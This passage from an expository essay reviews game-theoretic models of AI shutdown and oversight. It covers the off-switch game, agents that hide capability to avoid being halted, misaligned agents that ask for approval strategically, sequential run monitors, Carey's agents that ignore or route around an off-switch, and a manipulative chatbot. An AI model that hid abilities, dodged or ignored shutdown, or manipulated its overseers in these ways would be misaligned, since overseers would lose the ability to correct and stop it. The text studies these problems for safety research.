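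Better information can leave such a human worse off. Suppose she may be in one of three situations, the agent sees either A or B, and all six combinations are equally likely. The action is worth 1 in the first situation and −4 in the third. In the second, it is worth 2 if the agent sees A and −3 if it sees B. A human who can tell all three situations apart presses the switch in the second, where the action is worth −0.5 on average, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If she can't tell the first two apart, she allows the action in both, because it is worth 0.25 on average across them. The agent then switches itself off when it sees B and asks when it sees A, and the expected payoff rises to 1/2. An agent could therefore have an incentive to give her less information.

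A human who takes the request into account can have the full information and still get 1/2. If she knows that the agent asks only when it sees A, she can infer from a request in the second situation that the action is worth 2, so she allows it.

### Requests that warn of danger

In the warehouse, a request for approval could be bad news. Tong compares two ways the operator might respond to a request in a single round. The robot knows that the fast reach is hazardous, but it is unsure what she values. It assigns probability b = 0.5 to her losing 840 from the hazardous action, as she in fact would. The other possibility is that she has different priorities and the action would not harm her even though it is hazardous. Asking reduces both players' payoffs by 100, and intervening carries no penalty.

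First suppose she treats the request as uninformative. Her estimate of the hazard stays at 0.30, below her threshold q* of about 0.34, so she would allow the action if asked. The robot can predict this. A request would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead with the hazardous reach without asking.

If she knows that the robot asks only when it sees danger, a request raises her estimate from 0.30 to 1, and she presses the switch. The loss for the round is 100 instead of 840.

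The robot must still decide whether asking is worth the cost, because she may not be the person who would be harmed. Let h be the harm, c the cost of intervening and c_ask the cost of asking. By asking, the robot always loses c_ask, and with probability b it saves h − c. It should ask if b × (h − c) > c_ask, which gives the threshold

b* = c_ask / (h − c) = 100/840 ≈ 0.12.

The robot's b is 0.5, so it should ask. The formula does not include q, the frequency of hazards, because the robot faces this choice only after it has seen a hazard. The value of q affects only the average gain over all proposals, which is 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

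Avoidable harm occurs when b is above 0.12 and q is at or below 0.34. In this region, the robot knows that the action is dangerous and that stopping it would probably help, but it doesn't ask the operator who ignores the request as evidence, because she would rely on her prior belief. She is in this region because hazards are fairly uncommon, so a robot with a better safety record could leave her more exposed to the hazards that remain. If b is below 0.12, asking isn't worthwhile with either operator. If b is above 0.12 and q is above 0.34, both operators would press the switch when asked, so the robot asks both.

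A request can be credible without proving danger. As with the creaking rack, with q at 0.30 she should press if requests are at least 1.19 times as likely for hazardous proposals as for safe ones. A robot that asked about every hazard could therefore also ask about up to 84 per cent of its safe proposals, and she should still press every time. She would then block many safe actions, so this would be a poor way to use the robot. If only 1 per cent of proposals are hazardous, the ratio has to exceed about 51, and the robot can ask about no more than 2 per cent of the safe ones. Tong recommends making requests scarce so that they stay informative, and this matters most where hazards are rare.

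### When the agent's goals differ

Both games assume that the agent shares the human's payoff. Without that assumption, the agent may gain by misleading her. Economists study this problem with signalling games, in which an informed sender chooses a message and a receiver responds to it. Here the sender is the agent, not the human as in Benavoli and colleagues' game. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (2026) describes the two extremes. If sender and receiver have the same payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If their payoffs are exactly opposed, the receiver learns nothing from the message, because the sender would exploit any meaning she gave it.

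A robot may still ask for approval when its goals differ slightly from the operator's. Suppose the warehouse robot shares the operator's payoff but also gains v whenever it carries out its action. It loses this bonus if she presses the button, so it asks about a hazard only if b × (h − c − v) > c_ask. With b = 0.5, it still asks as long as v is below 640. Above that, it acts without asking, even though its payoff includes her losses.

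Suppose the operator doesn't know whether the robot is on her side, and gives probability m to its wanting the opposite of what she wants. A helpful robot asks only about hazardous actions, while a hostile one takes those without asking and asks only about safe actions, hoping that she will stop them. With q = 0.30, allowing an action after a request has an expected loss of 252 × (1 − m) and an expected gain of 301 × m, so she should press as long as m is below about 46 per cent. She also has no chance to stop the actions that the robot takes without asking, and if m is 20 per cent, about one in ten of those is hazardous.

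An agent's pattern of requests might reveal its goals. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that a human's intervention is worse for a badly aligned agent than for a well-aligned one, because the action she prefers is further from the one it prefers. Willingness to ask could then work like a qualification that only able job applicants find worth getting. But the frequency of requests would be a poor measure, because a misaligned agent could ask often about matters on which it agrees with her, or has little to lose, and act alone on the rest. A useful test would also have to consider what the agent asks about.

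### When the agent's type is hidden

Several models go further and assume the agent is either aligned or misaligned, and that the human can't tell which. These models suggest different rules for her.

In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), a designer limits an AI system's influence in advance. She must decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, and treating one who doesn't is worth −1. She can give the system extra information about the patients. An aligned system truthfully reports how this information relates to the need for treatment. A misaligned system gives the most harmful report that agrees with what the designer already knows, because she would catch any other.

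Suppose that 25 per cent of patients need treatment, and a designer decides how much influence an AI system has over who gets it. Without the system, nobody is treated and her payoff is 0. If she lets the system pick out a quarter of the patients, her payoff is 0.25 at best, if it picks exactly those who need treatment, and −0.25 at worst, if it picks only patients who don't. If she gives it only an attribute that separates 1 per cent of the patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1 per cent of patients to be wrongly treated, but it can also do little good. The potential gain and loss grow at the same rate as the system's influence increases, so a designer who takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases should give the system full influence if she puts more than half the weight on the best case, and none if she puts less. When the share of patients who need treatment is closer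 to 50 per cent, a misaligned system has more ways to lie, and an intermediate level of influence can be best. As the designer grows more pessimistic, she should withdraw the system first from the groups in which she already has a good idea of what to do.

This is a rule for deciding, before any requests arrive, which ones to listen to. It is deliberately pessimistic, since the misaligned system is assumed to be all-knowing and to want only to do harm. An agent whose goals merely differ from the human's would often give good advice. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats both alignment and capability as uncertain and considers when an imperfectly aligned agent is good enough to delegate to.

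The human could also test the agent. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues in which the human gives the agent tasks without revealing which are tests. If the agent's memory is imperfect and she can run enough tests, she does as well as if she knew its type. Some misaligned agents eventually reveal themselves by mistake, and others behave well for fear of detection. The result depends on the agent being unable to tell a test from real work.

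*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a human who must decide whether to halt an agent after an evaluation of its capability. She can't observe its alignment, which is independent of its capability. A weak agent is worth M to her. A capable one helps her if it is aligned and harms her if it isn't, and she expects to lose D by letting it continue. So she would halt any agent she knew to be capable. A capable agent can give up some of its payoff to hide its ability, and the evaluation detects the concealment with probability η.

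If the human halts every agent that looks capable, then a capable agent that values continuing will hide its ability, as long as the cost of hiding is less than 1 − η times the value of continuing. This is true of aligned agents as well as misaligned ones, so hiding is no evidence of misalignment. Mohseni shows that in every equilibrium without randomised choices, all capable agents hide, and the human halts those that look capable and lets the others continue. For this to be her best response, the prior probability that an agent is capable must be no higher than

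M / (M + (1 − η) × D).

With M = 1, D = 8 and η = 0.5, the limit is 20 per cent. If 10 per cent of agents are capable, she expects to gain 0.9 from the weak ones and lose 0.4 to the capable ones that escape detection, so she is still right to let an agent continue if it looks weak. The evaluation only halves her expected loss to capable agents, which would be 0.8 without it.

Mohseni advises against deciding to halt an agent based on capability alone, because this gives every capable agent a reason to conceal what it can do. Requests for approval would have the same problem. If the human switches off every agent that reports danger, an agent that wants to keep running has a reason not to report it. Better detection would help, since hiding stops being worthwhile once η is high enough. But the human would then halt every capable agent, including the aligned ones, unless she also had some evidence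 of what each agent was trying to do.

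## Repeated decisions and the timing of shutdown

A human who is unsure about an agent can often delay her decision. She can look again before she decides, or let the agent run for a while and see what happens. Either way her estimate of the agent improves, but looking again takes time, and an agent left running may do harm that she can't undo.

### Looking again

Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem, and *Optimal Stopping and Applications* traces the field to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald (1945) proposed in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* that one check the evidence after every observation and stop as soon as it favours one hypothesis strongly enough.

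QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem*, a lecture on economic modelling, recasts this as a decision by someone who has a prior belief and knows what each mistake would cost. The warehouse operator is in that position. She loses 840 by allowing a hazardous action and 430 by stopping a safe one. Let q be her probability of a hazard, d the cost of another look, and J(q) her expected loss if she decides as well as possible from now on. Then

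J(q) = min{840q, 430(1 − q), d + E[J(q′)]},

where q′ is her belief after the next look. The three terms are the expected losses from allowing the action, pressing the switch and looking again.

The best rule has two cut-offs. She allows the action if q is below the lower one, presses if q is above the upper one, and looks again if q is in between. As the cost of a look rises, the cut-offs move closer together until they meet at q*, her threshold of 0.34 for an immediate decision. They must meet by the time a look costs 840 × 430 / (840 + 430) = 284, because even perfect information is never worth more than that to her.

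Suppose she has a camera that gives a warning 80 per cent of the time if the bracket is broken and 20 per cent of the time if it is sound. If the readings are independent, each warning multiplies the odds of a hazard by four and each all-clear divides them by four, so she only needs to track the number of warnings minus the number of all-clears. The table gives her best rule when q starts at 0.30. The expected loss includes the loss from taking readings.

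| Cost of a reading | Presses when warnings lead by | Allows when all-clears lead by | Average number of readings | Hazards missed | Safe actions stopped | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 3.6 | 6% | 1.5% | 56 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 24% | 5% | 140 |
| 150 | never looks | allows at once | 0 | 100% | 0 | 252 |

At 10 a reading, she ends up either 96 per cent sure that the bracket is broken or 97 per cent sure that it is sound. If she had to fix the number of readings in advance, she would need eight to do as well. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average.

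### Checking a run at every step

An overseer who checks a running agent after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of stopping a good run by mistake, and the checks are independent, then 20 checks will stop 64 per cent of good runs.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a sequential test to avoid this. A separate program scores each of the agent's steps. After each step, the method computes how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a run that will fail than in one that will succeed. If this ratio is exact, the chance that it ever reaches 20 during a successful run is at most 5 per cent, however long the run. In practice the method has to estimate the ratio from past runs, so it also uses past successful runs to set the threshold. It needs at least 59 successful runs to be 95 per cent confident that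 the false-alarm rate is no more than 5 per cent. In tests on six datasets, the method controlled false alarms better than the alternatives and caught more failing runs. On one dataset, it kept up to 90 per cent of the agent's accuracy while using 80 per cent of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

*Learn then Bet* (2026) goes a step further and builds the requirements of such a test into the training of the monitor itself.

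A guarantee about false alarms does not account for the stakes, however. If only 1 per cent of runs are harmful, a ratio of 20 raises the probability of harm to 17 per cent, still below the warehouse operator's threshold. But if a missed failure would be catastrophic, 20 may be far too high. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user can swap the two hypotheses to control the rate of missed failures instead.

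### Watching while harm occurs

The camera lets the operator gather evidence while the robot waits. Often, though, she can learn whether an agent is safe only by letting it act. Each round then benefits her if the agent is safe, but may cause the accident she was worried about if it is harmful.

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies this problem for new equipment that fails at random, at either a high or a low rate. The user should stop using the equipment once her belief that the rate is high passes a cut-off. Suppose a faulty machine breaks down once a month on average and a sound one once every ten months, and she starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that hers is faulty. A month without a breakdown lowers this to 4 per cent, whereas a breakdown at the start would raise it to 53 per cent.

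Because running the agent also teaches her something, she should sometimes allow an action that she expects to do harm on balance. Let V be the future gain she can expect if the agent is safe and she lets it show this. If she will stop the agent after this round unless it proves safe, she should allow the action when

q < (f_L + V) / (f_L + V − f_H),

where f_L and f_H are, as before, the utilities of the safe and the harmful action. With V = 0 this is her usual threshold of 0.34. In the warehouse, a sound rack gives itself away 95 per cent of the time, because the robot then makes a faster pick than a broken rack would permit. With one more retrieval to come, V is 0.95 × 430 = 408.5 and the threshold rises to 0.50. With nine more to come, it is 0.83.

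That last figure looks reckless, and it depends on the loss being limited to 840. If the accident could kill someone, and she valued a death at −100,000, the threshold with nine more retrievals would be 4 per cent. The original figure also depends on her having no other way to learn. If she can stop the robot and inspect the bracket at a cost of 10, she has little reason to experiment on the rack. Stopping is usually easier to reverse than continuing, since she can switch the robot back on but can't undo a death.

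### How long it takes to learn from outcomes

A human who ignores the agent's requests may still learn from its results. Tong works out how long this takes when the agent's proposals are either all safe or all harmful. The human keeps allowing them until her estimate q passes the threshold q*.

It is easiest to measure her belief in log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), because each outcome then simply adds an amount to it. If the proposals are harmful, the average amount is η, the information per round. Let L be the distance in log-odds between her initial belief and q*, and M the largest amount that one outcome can add. The expected number of rounds before she crosses the threshold, E[τ], satisfies

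L/η ≤ E[τ] ≤ (L + M)/η.

When she crosses, her log-odds have moved by at least L and at most L + M. By Wald's identity, the expected movement equals η × E[τ], which gives both bounds on E[τ].

For example, moving from a belief of 0.10 to one of 0.34 is a distance of about 1.53, which takes at least 15 rounds on average when η = 0.1. If she loses 840 per round, she loses about 12,800 before she is willing to press. If her initial belief were 0.01, it would take at least 39 rounds and she would lose about 33,000, so an agent with a good reputation can do much more damage before she is willing to switch it off.

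An η of about 0.1 describes fairly weak evidence, such as complaints that follow 40 per cent of a harmful agent's actions and 20 per cent of a safe one's. The toppling stack is far more informative. It can't happen on a sound rack, so seeing it once is conclusive, and Tong's bounds don't apply because M would be infinite. Starting from 0.30, the operator passes her threshold after one round with the broken bracket whatever happens, since even a normal pick is twice as likely there as on a sound rack. Slow learning is therefore a danger mainly where harm is serious but hard to see, as with a coding agent whose faulty change causes occasional login failures.

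### Warning her early

The agent could shorten this period with a warning. Tong considers a robot that asks whenever its action is hazardous and never otherwise. The operator decides whether she is willing to intervene before she sees whether the robot has asked, so the first warning comes too late to change her decision in that round. But it raises her estimate to 1, and she presses from the next round on.

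As in the one-round game, b is the probability the robot gives to the hazardous action harming her, h is that harm, and c and c_ask are the costs of intervening and asking. Let γ, a number below 1, be the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. Warning her in every round is better than never warning her if

b > c_ask / (γ × (h − c)).

This threshold equals the one-round threshold divided by γ, because the loss from the first warning is immediate and the benefit starts a round later. With γ = 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.12 to 0.13, still well below the robot's b of 0.5. Over the first 15 rounds, the operator who objects to the hazard loses 840 + 15 × 100 = 2,340 with warnings and 12,600 without them.

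Tong's condition compares warning with staying silent forever. The best combination of warning and learning from outcomes is still unknown. The robot's policy is also wasteful because it keeps asking an operator who has shown that she doesn't mind.

### A press that means "try something else"

In the models so far, pressing the switch stops the agent for one round, and the agent always complies. The essay about the household robot that asks before it picks up each mug drops the assumption that the agent complies. In its version of the off-switch game, the human can tell the agent to shut down, but the agent decides whether to do so.

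The game has 100 rounds and two actions, A and B. In each round, A is worth −1 to the human and B is worth 1. The agent proposes A, and she tells it to shut down. If this were the only round, it would have no reason to refuse. But 99 rounds remain, and the agent doesn't know what B is worth. If it thinks 1 and −1 are equally likely, and a rational human will tell it which is right, then staying on has an expected value to her of 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, while shutting down is worth 0. So the agent treats her order to shut down as a rejection of A, does nothing for the rest of the round, and then proposes B.

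A third button, "wait", removes this ambiguity by letting the human reject the proposal but leave the agent on. A rational human will choose "wait" if any other action would help her. When she chooses shutdown instead, the agent can infer that it has nothing worthwhile to offer, and it no longer gains by staying on.

With the new button, though, she has to know whether anything the agent might propose later is better than stopping, whereas in the one-round game she only has to know this about the current action. The solution is also sensitive to mistakes. Neither of them loses anything if the agent proposes B and she refuses, so if the agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she meant "wait" and that B is worth 1, staying on is worth 0.05 × 99, or about 5, and it again prefers to ignore her.

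### Long plans and constant questions

With many rounds, the agent can propose a whole plan, including what it will do after each of the human's possible answers. Such plans are hard to judge, so her error rate probably rises with their length. An agent that knows this has more reason to overrule her. One remedy is for her to approve only plans in which the agent checks with her before each small step.

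This works only if small steps are much easier to judge. Suppose she wrongly stops a good ten-step plan 10 per cent of the time when she judges it as a whole. If she wrongly stopped each good step just as often, and one press ended the plan, only 35 per cent of good plans would finish. To do as well as before, she could wrongly stop at most about 1 per cent of good steps.

The number of questions also grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent that takes account of the human's time will ask early and then less often, because one answer can inform many later decisions. In the hotel example with an agent that is 90 per cent sure, asking a rational human gains only 0.5. If she will make the same trip 20 times, asking once at the start gains 10.

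Asking less often is risky when some mistakes are irreparable. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in each round has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one for 1,000 rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. They prove that in general any method either asks constantly or is almost certain to end in catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a class that the agent could learn in a world without catastrophes, the share of rounds in which it has to ask can fall towards zero.

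*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The human answers many questions at first and fewer later, but she must always remain available because the agent may still encounter something unfamiliar. The guarantee also requires that the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

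### The Oversight Game

The human in these models always considers a request when it comes. *The Oversight Game* (October 2025) also lets her choose whether to pay attention. In each round, a trained agent, which the designers leave unchanged, proposes an action. A control layer around the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee.

| | The human trusts | The human oversees |
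|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| The agent asks | The action goes ahead | She may keep it, replace it or shut the agent down |

The overseer can intervene only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee. The model has this restriction because it is meant for settings where forcing an agent to stop would be impractical or impossible. Shutdown is permanent in this model, unlike in Tong's game.

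The main guarantee concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting in some situation while the human's policy stays the same. If the switch doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either. This holds under two conditions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that both players' expected payoffs contain a common part, Φ:

agent's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy,

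human's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's policy.

The second condition, the ask-burden condition, is that the human's extra term does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking. In other words, she gets no separate benefit from being asked. The proof uses the fact that the agent can't change its own extra term, so if it doesn't lose by switching from asking to acting, Φ has not fallen. The human's payoff changes by the change in Φ plus the change in her extra term. Under the ask-burden condition her extra term does not fall either, so she doesn't lose from the switch.

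The guarantee depends largely on these conditions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, which makes the guarantee immediate because whatever is good for one is good for the other. *The Oversight Game* also offers a version with different rewards, in which the human can only allow the action or shut the agent down. But that version assumes the action is worth at least as much to her as to the agent. An action worth 5 to the agent and −20 to her, the kind of case in which she most needs a switch, would break this assumption.

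The guarantee also does not mean that acting is safe. When the warehouse robot stops asking an operator who ignores its requests, both players avoid the loss in payoff from asking, so the guarantee holds even though the stack still falls.

The result is still useful when the conditions fail slightly. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per round, the agent's switch lowers the human's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). This limit is loose, since it equals 40 when κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

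A second theorem covers players who share a reward with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. If some pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, one such pair does so with the least oversight, and neither player can further reduce the penalties for asking and overseeing without risking an unsafe action. However, the designer has to list the unsafe actions in advance, so the theorem offers no protection against unlisted dangers.

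The first experiment uses a grid of 10 by 12 squares. After the agent had learned an efficient route to a goal, the experimenters put lava in three places along it. The simulated human can recognise lava but doesn't know the way, so when she intervenes she picks a safe move at random. The penalty is 50 for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. After 2,500 rounds of training, the share of unsafe moves had fallen from about 15 per cent to zero. Both players began by intervening about half the time and ended at 28 per cent. They also learned to avoid the lava with different penalties.

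The second experiment, which is closer to real work, turns 144 scenarios about AI assistants into short sequences of safe and risky steps. In one, a user asks the assistant to give guests access to a smart lock but doesn't make clear who the guests are or how long they may stay. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters learned to play the agent and the human on 114 of the scenarios, then coordinated almost perfectly on the other 30.

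| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| The "human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

Here too the two players shared a reward, and each risky step they missed in training could bring a penalty. A real overseer has no such training signal and may go months without seeing the harm her inattention allowed. Like Tong's operator, she would then learn slowly, if at all.

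## What the human is assumed to know

To decide well in the off-switch game, the human needs to know only U, how much better or worse the proposed action is for her than stopping. But to know U, she has to know what she wants, what the agent will do if she lets it proceed, what will result, and what would happen if she stopped it. The agent's reason to wait for her also depends on whether it shares her payoff and whether each of them knows how the other behaves.

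### Her own preferences

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof that an agent never loses by waiting requires a rational human, and she can act rationally only if she knows what is good for her. Suppose that the human in Russell's hotel example underrates comfort, and so undervalues every booking by 10. She then refuses all bookings worth less than 10 to her, including some she would have enjoyed. If U lies between −40 and 60, her error hardly matters, because waiting for her is worth 17.5 instead of 18, and booking at once is worth only 10. If U lies between −10 and 90, waiting is worth 40, the same as booking at once. If she undervalued bookings by 20 in this second case, waiting would be worth 38.5, and the agent would book without asking.

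The agent can't easily find out that she is mistaken. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human overrides, points out that nobody can infer both what a person wants and how rational she is from her behaviour alone. A press could come from a rational human who dislikes the hotel or from a human who would love it but reliably picks the wrong button. To tell them apart, the agent has to assume something about her errors. What it learns from a press depends on that assumption, and more presses can't show whether the assumption is right.

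### The action and its consequences

The rational policy is best for the human only if the agent does exactly what it announced. Suppose a proposal is worth 10, but with probability s the agent will instead do something worth −90. Allowing it is worth 10 × (1 − s) − 90 × s = 10 − 100s, so she should press the switch if s is above 10 per cent. To estimate s she needs evidence about the agent, which she can't get by studying the proposal more closely. This problem doesn't arise in the original game, because an agent that shares her payoff has no reason to deceive her.

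The human must also foresee what the action will lead to. A rational human with a noisy estimate makes the best decision her information allows, but she sometimes permits harm. If the agent has information she lacks, it may do better by not asking her, as with the legacy code in the File Deletion Game.

### The cost of switching off

The payoff of zero for switching off is misleading if the human takes it to mean that stopping does no harm. For example, a system in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous to switch off directly (Carey and Everitt, 2023, *Human Control*).

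Suppose such an agent is halfway through moving a city's supply from one power line to another. The human thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its plan is faulty. Finishing is worth 20 if the plan is sound and −100 if it is faulty, so the expected utility of finishing is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100 = −28. Before the agent started, stopping it would have left the network as it was, for a payoff of 0, so she should have pressed the switch then. Stopping it abruptly halfway cuts off part of the city, for a payoff of −50. Finishing is now better by 22, even though she is no more confident in the plan.

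If stopping is worth s and the probability of a fault is q, she should press when 20 × (1 − q) − 100 × q < s, which simplifies to q > (20 − s)/120.

| How she stops the agent | Payoff from stopping | She should press if a fault is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 0 | 17% |
| Halfway, abruptly | −50 | 58% |
| Halfway, with a safe handover | −5 | 21% |

If a safe handover is available, she should stop the agent after all, since −5 is better than −28. Carey and Everitt similarly describe the ideal shutdown as one in which the agent stops influencing the world and responsibly returns control to the user.

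A human who doesn't know about the blackout will press the abrupt switch. If the agent shares her payoff and her doubts about the plan but knows about the blackout, it will calculate that waiting for her is worth −50 and finishing is worth −28. The value of waiting, Δ, is therefore −22. Because she doesn't know what stopping would do, the agent has no reason to defer to her and finishes without asking.

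### How each expects the other to behave

To calculate Δ, the agent needs a correct model of the human's policy. The human also needs to know in which situations the agent asks, or she may misread its requests, as the warehouse operator did.

Carey and Everitt construct a case in which an agent does serious damage because its model of the human is wrong. The human wants one of three things and tells the agent which. If the agent leaves her alone and does as she says, the expected utility is 2/3. It can also manipulate her, which distorts her answer, and then correct for the distortion. If it knows exactly how her answers are distorted, the expected utility is more than 2/3. If it assumes the wrong kind of distortion, the expected utility is −2/3. Leaving her alone gives 2/3 in either case, so it is the better policy for an agent with serious doubts about its model of her.

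### An agent with a faulty goal

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* drops the assumption that the agent always shares the human's payoff. The off-switch game belongs to a wider family of games called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the agent tries to maximise the human's reward but has to learn what that reward is from her behaviour.

In Carey's setup, the agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the human knows θ, and therefore whether the risky option is worth 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the agent score the risky option as 2 + 52θ. The agent never considers this possibility. At each step the human recommends an action, and the agent assumes that she recommends the best one at least 99 per cent of the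 time. For each version of the game, Carey asks whether the human has any policy that gives her a positive expected payoff.

Without an off-switch, none would. The faulty agent scores the risky option as either 2 or 54, so it always takes that option. With probability 0.05, the agent is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. This lowers her expected payoff by 2.5, and she can win at most 2 in the other cases.

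Adding an off-switch doesn't help if the agent can decide whether to obey it. The faulty agent scores shutting down at 0 and the risky option at 2 or more, so no belief about θ would make it prefer to stop. It therefore treats the human's order as a mistake and carries on.

If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey, the human can do well by recommending the safe option and ordering a shutdown whenever the agent reaches the point where the switch works. A correct agent takes the safe option and never reaches that point, while a faulty one does and she shuts it down. Her expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

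This solution fails if the agent can avoid that point. The faulty agent knows it would have to obey the human there, so it avoids it, and her expected payoff is negative again.

Carey then considers two ways to make the detour less attractive. If the programmers give the agent a reward of 100 for shutting down, the faulty agent shuts itself down, but so does the correct one, and the human's payoff is 0. If they instead offer the agent the reward it would have expected from carrying on, as in the compensation scheme that Soares and colleagues studied, the result depends on whether the agent would gain or lose even slightly from the detour. If it would lose 0.01, it doesn't take the detour, and the human can win 0.9 as before. But if it would gain 0.01, perhaps because it can reuse the switch's parts, it avoids the switch and the human loses.

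Under Soares and colleagues' four conditions, an agent that accepts correction should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to press the button itself, and build only machines that also obey. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Carey's work, identifies four scenarios that violate these conditions: the agent that ignores the order, the agent that takes the detour, the agent that shuts itself down for the reward, and the agent that profits from avoiding the switch.

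A defender of the off-switch game could reply that the faulty agent should have been less certain of its own scoring. In the version without a switch, suppose the agent gives some probability to a sign error in that scoring. If the human recommends the safe option, either she has made a mistake or the risky option is worth −50. If she makes a mistake one time in 200, the faulty agent will follow her advice once it gives a sign error a probability of just over half a per cent.

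The calculation shows how little doubt an agent needs, but the doubt must be about the right thing. Carey argues that to be safe in this way, an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to rely on approximations, which could contain their own errors.

He makes the same objection to Milli and colleagues' remedy, in which the agent obeys at first and checks how well its model predicts the human's orders. Suppose the agent can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. The human orders the good one every time, so the agent's predictions look perfect. It then stops deferring to her and performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the agent will ignore every later order to stop.

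Carey concludes that an off-switch should work even if the rest of the system contains errors. He wants a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that monitors for shutdown orders and can override the agent. The agent should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework, so he is asking for an additional safeguard rather than rejecting the framework.

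### Vigilance

Carey and Everitt assume less about the human. She doesn't have to know U or always make the best choice, as long as she asks for a shutdown whenever her information favours one.

In their model, the agent first acts, perhaps in ways that influence the human. She then decides whether to request a shutdown (H = 0), the agent decides whether to comply, and the outcome is that it shuts down (S = 0) or carries on. Let I be the information she has when she decides. U is now her utility however things turn out, and U_off is what her utility would be if the agent shut down. She is vigilant if

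E[U | I] < E[U_off | I] implies H = 0.

The agent is obedient if

Pr(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where "do" means that we suppose she makes the request, even in situations where she normally wouldn't. It is cautious if

E[U_off] ≥ 0,

so that shutting it down does no harm on average. An agent has the property of shutdown instructability if it is obedient, it is cautious, and the human is certain to be vigilant when dealing with it. The last condition rules out an agent that deceives or threatens her to avoid a request.

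An agent with this property gives the human an expected utility of at least zero, the neutral level. The proof has two cases. When her information favours shutdown, she asks for it and the agent stops, so she gets U_off. Otherwise, her expected utility is at least as high as if the agent had stopped. So E[U] ≥ E[U_off], and caution guarantees that E[U_off] is at least zero.

The definition permits any number of unnecessary shutdowns because each one gives her U_off, which satisfies this guarantee. A human who knows almost nothing about the agent can therefore still be vigilant, if necessary by requesting shutdown every time. Better information about what the agent will do lets her remain vigilant with fewer requests.

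She loses benefits by making those extra requests. In the hotel example, a human who refuses every booking is vigilant but gets 0 instead of a possible 18. Too much caution can also lead an agent that maximises her payoff to bypass her. Carey and Everitt avoid this difficulty by requiring obedience, whereas in the off-switch game obedience is meant to follow from the agent's incentives.

A vigilant human can also let serious accidents happen. The warehouse operator expected to gain 49 by allowing the fast reach, so she was vigilant in allowing it, even though the bracket was broken. The guarantee covers her average result over all such proposals.

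### Alignment and obstruction

An agent could also shut down at the right times without anyone's asking. Carey and Everitt call it shutdown aligned if, for every I that can occur,

E[U | I] < E[U_off | I] implies Pr(S = 0 | I) = 1.

Together with caution, this guarantees that E[U] is at least zero. It also means the human doesn't have to supervise the agent constantly, but she has less control.

Carey and Everitt illustrate the difference with a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some users value the conversation and others don't. A respectful chatbot does not interfere with the user's decision and stops if she asks, which gives an expected utility of 1/2. Another chatbot manipulates her into requesting the opposite of what would be good for her, then does the opposite of what she requests. This chatbot is shutdown aligned because it stops whenever it should.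 But if her values changed so that she only wanted it to obey, its expected utility would be −1, whereas shutting it down would give 0.

This kind of change is the basis of non-obstruction, an idea that Carey and Everitt take from the researcher Alexander Turner. Consider a list of ways in which the human's utility function might have been different, each with a matching change in her behaviour. The agent is non-obstructive if, in every case i on the list,

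Eᵢ[U] ≥ Eᵢ[U_off],

where Eᵢ is the expected value after the change. (The printed definition has a strict inequality, but the proofs need this one.) Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is non-obstructive, for all changes that leave her as vigilant as before, if and only if it is obedient and ensures her vigilance. Shutdown alignment is not enough, as the second chatbot shows.

The two approaches can still lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an agent is shutdown aligned and cautious, controls its own shutdown and doesn't always shut down. If it also remains uncertain about the human's values, it has to let her judge and then follow the requests she actually makes.

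### An agent that makes itself indispensable

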